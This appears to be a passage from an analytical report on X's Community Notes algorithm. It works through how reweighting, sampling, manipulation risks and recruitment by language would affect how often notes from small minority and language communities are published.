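The simplest weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people who rated a note belong to a religious minority that makes up 10% of the population. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.02 = 5, and each of the other 980 gets 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92. The weights still add up to 1,000, but the minority now accounts for 100 of that total instead of 20.

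If the minority's ratings average 0.1 and the others' average 0.9, the weighted mean is 0.82, down from 0.884 before reweighting. With a baseline of 0.3 and raters near the middle of the axis, the note's intercept falls from about 0.58 to 0.52, and X would still publish it. Representing the group in proportion to its population does not give it a veto. With these numbers, each member would have to count about 16 times as much as another rater before the intercept fell to 0.40.

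Unequal weights also make the overall result less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here this is 1,000² / 1,326.5, or about 754. The platform has given up the equivalent of 246 raters to correct the balance.

The effective sample size of 754 applies to the estimate for everyone together. The estimate for the minority still rests on 20 people. If half of the minority would approve the note, the approval rate in a random sample of 20 has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, with or without the weights. Two minority members who press the wrong button now affect the overall result as much as ten would have before weighting.

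Larger weights reduce the penalty's effect on occasional raters. If X averages its penalties, as its code suggests, the model places a person with ten ratings at about 20% of the position that best fits those ratings. With a weight of 5, this rises to 56%. This is useful if her ten ratings are typical of her views, but the model will fit any unrepresentative ratings just as closely. Weighting also provides no evidence that two members agree if they have never rated the same note.

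X could reweight ratings without knowing who belongs to which group, by dividing the weight of each person's ratings by the number they have given. Every rater would then count equally in fitting the axis. In the 2026 data, if a group made up 2% of raters but its members had given only 20 ratings each, it would supply about 0.2% of the ratings. Weighting raters equally would raise the group's influence on the fit to 2% and reduce the influence of the highly active and polarized contributors described above.

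Giving every rater the same total weight would make the estimates much less precise. With the earlier averages of 1,230 ratings for the most active tenth of raters and 85 for everyone else, the effective number of ratings falls to about 47% of the actual number. It would also reward people for opening extra accounts, since ten accounts with 20 ratings each would count ten times as much as one account with 200.

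### Choosing the weights

Inverse-propensity weighting gives each rating a weight of one divided by the probability that the rater would have rated the note. A rating from someone with a 10% chance of rating the note counts ten times, because it represents that person and nine similar people who did not rate it.

Suppose 100 members of a religious minority see a note about one of their rituals, and 40 of them object to it. Objectors have a 50% chance of rating the note and the other 60 members have a 10% chance, so X receives 20 rejections and six approvals. Rejections make up 77% of the ratings, although only 40% of the members object. The correct weights count each rejection as two people and each approval as ten, which recovers the 40% figure.

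The method works only if the probabilities are right. In this example they depend on each person's opinion, which X cannot see for people who did not rate. If X knew only that 26 of the 100 members had rated the note, it would give all 26 the same weight and still conclude that 77% object. The method also fails for people who have no chance of rating the note, such as members of a community that follows different accounts and never sees the post.

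Random notifications could supply the missing information. If 40% of randomly sampled members reject a note and 77% of the volunteers do, X can work out that objectors are about five times as likely as other members to volunteer. But X would need enough sampled members to estimate the 40%, so it would again face the problem of finding members of a small group through random sampling. Chen and Bayati's adjusted penalty would not correct for the difference in volunteering, because it too assumes that the chance of observing a rating doesn't depend on the rating.

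Poststratification sorts ratings into groups after collecting them, averages them within each group, and combines the averages, weighting each by its group's share of the population. Andreou and Sirivianos used this kind of calculation to adjust publication rates in small languages, but they grouped notes with similar numbers of ratings. When the groups consist of raters, the method assumes that the members of each group who rated are typical of those who did not.

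Someone also has to decide which population the shares refer to, and this can't be decided on statistical grounds alone. A minority could make up 2% of a country's raters, 5% of its X users and 10% of its residents. Its members would then get a weight of 1, 2.5 or 5, depending on the population chosen. Each choice can be defended, because raters do the work, users see the notes, and residents bear the consequences if a false claim leads to violence.

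Analysts often stabilize the averages of small groups by pulling them toward the overall average. Suppose three members rate a note and all reject it, while the overall average is 0.88. If the adjustment counts as much as ten ratings at that overall average, the estimate for the group is

(3 × 0 + 10 × 0.88) / 13 = 0.68

The method would estimate that the members mostly like a note they all rejected. This is a sensible guess if groups usually agree, but it discounts the unusual group much as the penalty in X's model does.

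A worst-group objective fits the model to minimize the largest average error in any group, regardless of each group's share of the population. This stops the model from improving its predictions for the majority by making them worse for everyone else. It requires a list of groups and enough ratings from each group to estimate that group's error.

With only one axis, this can make the overall fit much worse. In the earlier example, partisans rate four notes +, +, −, − or the reverse. Suppose members of the minority rate them +, −, +, − or the reverse, which is uncorrelated with the partisan pattern. If 98% of raters are partisans and 2% belong to the minority, the ordinary fit follows the partisan pattern and leaves 2% of the total variation unexplained. The worst-group fit places the axis halfway between the two patterns, where it explains half the variation in each group's ratings. The unexplained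 share for all raters therefore rises from 2% to 50%.

With two axes, the model can explain both patterns completely, so they no longer conflict. A worst-group measure may therefore be more useful for choosing the number of axes than for fitting a single axis. Adding an axis that helped only a small group would barely change the average error, but it could noticeably improve the worst-group measure.

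A group can have a high error even when the model has not neglected it. If many people in the group rate carelessly, its error will stay high however the model is fitted, and worst-group fitting will make the model less accurate for other groups by fitting noise. No one appears to have published a test of inverse-propensity weights, poststratification by rater group or worst-group fitting on X's ratings, so it is unclear how often these problems would arise in practice.

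### What weights do for manipulators

Giving some raters extra influence makes it more valuable to pose as one of them. The best evidence on how much influence manipulators need comes from a simulation in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran X's published code on invented ratings, so they knew which notes were truly helpful and could count the algorithm's mistakes.

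Each simulated dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. The researchers matched the distribution of ratings per rater and per note to X's real data from June 2025. Each rater and note had a position on one axis, drawn from two camps of equal size. The researchers then turned some raters into "bad raters", who treated helpful notes as unhelpful. In one version, the bad raters did this only to notes on one side of the axis.

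Bad raters who targeted one side blocked nearly all of its helpful notes once they made up about 20% of raters, while the other side's notes were hardly affected. If honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one camp, as few as 5% bad raters could be enough. X's agreement filter removed most of the bad raters when they were rare, but failed once there were enough of them to change the outcome.

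The simulation has no small group, only equally large camps, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that real bias has other dimensions, such as race, age and socioeconomic status. But an honest community that rejects every note of a certain kind would produce ratings much like those of the coordinated bad raters. The result can therefore also be read as a rough estimate of how large an honest minority must be to block such notes. This estimate is similar to the 8% and 25% in the earlier calculations for single notes.

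Weighting can increase the risk of manipulation, as the worked case of 20 members among 1,000 raters shows. Suppose 30 manipulators join and falsely claim to belong to the minority. Without weights, they are 3% of all raters. If each of them also received a weight of 5, they would have about 13% of the total weight, well inside the range in which the simulated attacks succeeded.

Recalculating the weights limits the damage. If X always adjusts the group's total weight to 10%, its 50 supposed members share that 10%, and the manipulators get 6%. However many false members join, their combined share can't exceed 10%. But this safeguard also reduces the genuine members' share from 10% to 4%.

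Random invitations are a better defense because manipulators can't choose which notes they rate. Suppose 10% of the people in a group's pool are manipulators. If anyone may rate, ten of them can all rate the same note. If X invites ten people from the pool at random and all of them answer, the chance that five or more are manipulators is about one in 600. The simulation also gives some support to random invitations, since the algorithm resisted attacks best when raters were unpolarized and rated notes from both camps equally.

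A stratified random sample would therefore serve small groups better than X's present sample or weights on volunteers, because it would reliably include them and make coordinated rating harder. It would still require a list of each group's members, with the privacy drawbacks described earlier, except where X already has a usable label, most obviously for language.

### Recruiting raters by language

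Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting raters in the languages that Community Notes reaches least, because their adjusted figures suggest that the main problem with Greek notes is too few ratings. For Greek, about 400 new raters may be enough. Raising the median note from 19 ratings to the global median of 37 would take about 18 more ratings on each of 1,921 notes, or some 35,000 in all. About 400 people could supply these if each gave 85 ratings, the average for the less active 90% of raters, and rated only Greek notes.

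If the publication rate then rose from 7.76% to the adjusted 11.68%, X would have published about 75 more Greek notes. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the adjusted rate is likely too high.

X could admit every qualified applicant in languages where notes lack ratings and continue to choose other applicants at random. According to openparliament.ca, the company told Canadian members of parliament that it had 800,000 contributors and brought in new ones every week through a "fair and randomized process". Random selection preserves the mix of languages among applicants, so if Greek speakers are 0.1% of applicants, they will be about 0.1% of new contributors.

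The new raters would also have to disagree with one another. Andreou and Sirivianos warn that recruiting more participants without seeking a range of viewpoints could deepen the existing tilt in the notes. Four hundred recruits who all supported one political party would add Greek ratings but might not produce any more agreement across camps.

Keeping contributors may be harder than recruiting them. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds evidence that having a note published encourages its writer to continue. Truong and colleagues report that the share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. Writers in a language such as Malayalam, where X had published none of 83 notes, lack this encouragement. The evidence concerns writers, but raters may also lose interest if the notes they support never appear.

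Community Notes as a whole has been shrinking. Indicator's *Community notes big in Japan* (2025) found 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, and 8.4% fewer active authors per month. It also describes Japan as a relative success, so a language community can do well while the rest of the program declines. But Japanese was already one of the largest languages on Community Notes, so its success doesn't show that a very small one could do the same.

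Automated notes could make the shortage of raters worse. X now lets developers' AI systems propose notes on posts in every language. If a small community gives 1,000 ratings to 50 notes, each note gets 20 on average. If AI systems add another 50 notes and the number of ratings stays the same, the average falls to 10. Machine translation could ease the shortage by letting people rate notes in languages they don't speak, as Andreou and Sirivianos suggest. But these outsiders might miss the context that a local note is meant to supply, and their ratings would reflect their own political divide.

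### Lowering the bar for small pools

X could also lower the intercept required to publish notes in small communities. By default, the group models in *sourcecode/scoring/mf_group_scorer.py* keep the usual 0.40. Andreou and Sirivianos advise against lowering it because their adjusted comparison gives no sign that the threshold is too strict. They also consider lowering it the riskiest option, because a coordinated group is easiest to assemble in a small, close-knit community.

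At the simulated range of 5–20%, a manipulator would need 10 to 40 accounts in a pool of 200 raters, but 50,000 to 200,000 in a pool of a million. These figures are only illustrations, because Truong and colleagues did not simulate a pool of 200.

The same threshold may be harder to reach in a small language, even though the rule doesn't depend on language. If X averages its penalties, the penalty on a note's intercept in the main model is equivalent to about 13.7 ratings. With a baseline of 0.3, a note that every rater finds helpful then needs 19 ratings to reach 0.40. Half of all Greek notes have 19 or fewer, so many of them could not pass even with unanimous support.

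Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would let 11 unanimous raters publish a note instead of 19. This would help honest communities, but a coordinated group would also need only 11 people. Finding eight more raters for a note with 11 would get it published under the existing rule without making manipulation easier. A separate model for the community could achieve part of the same result. If the community's notes averaged 30 ratings each, the averaged penalty would shrink to the equivalent of about 4.5 ratings, and six unanimous ratings could be enough for the intercept to reach the threshold. Notes would still have to meet other conditions, such as the minimum number of net helpful ratings.

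Some communities may have too few people to recruit. Andreou and Sirivianos suggest that these communities need fact-checking that does not depend on bridging, such as fact-checking by professional organizations. Recruiting by language also misses religious minorities whose members write in the majority language. For example, if a minority makes up 2% of Hindi speakers, hiring Hindi-speaking raters at random would bring in about one member for every 50 hires, so X would have to find them another way.
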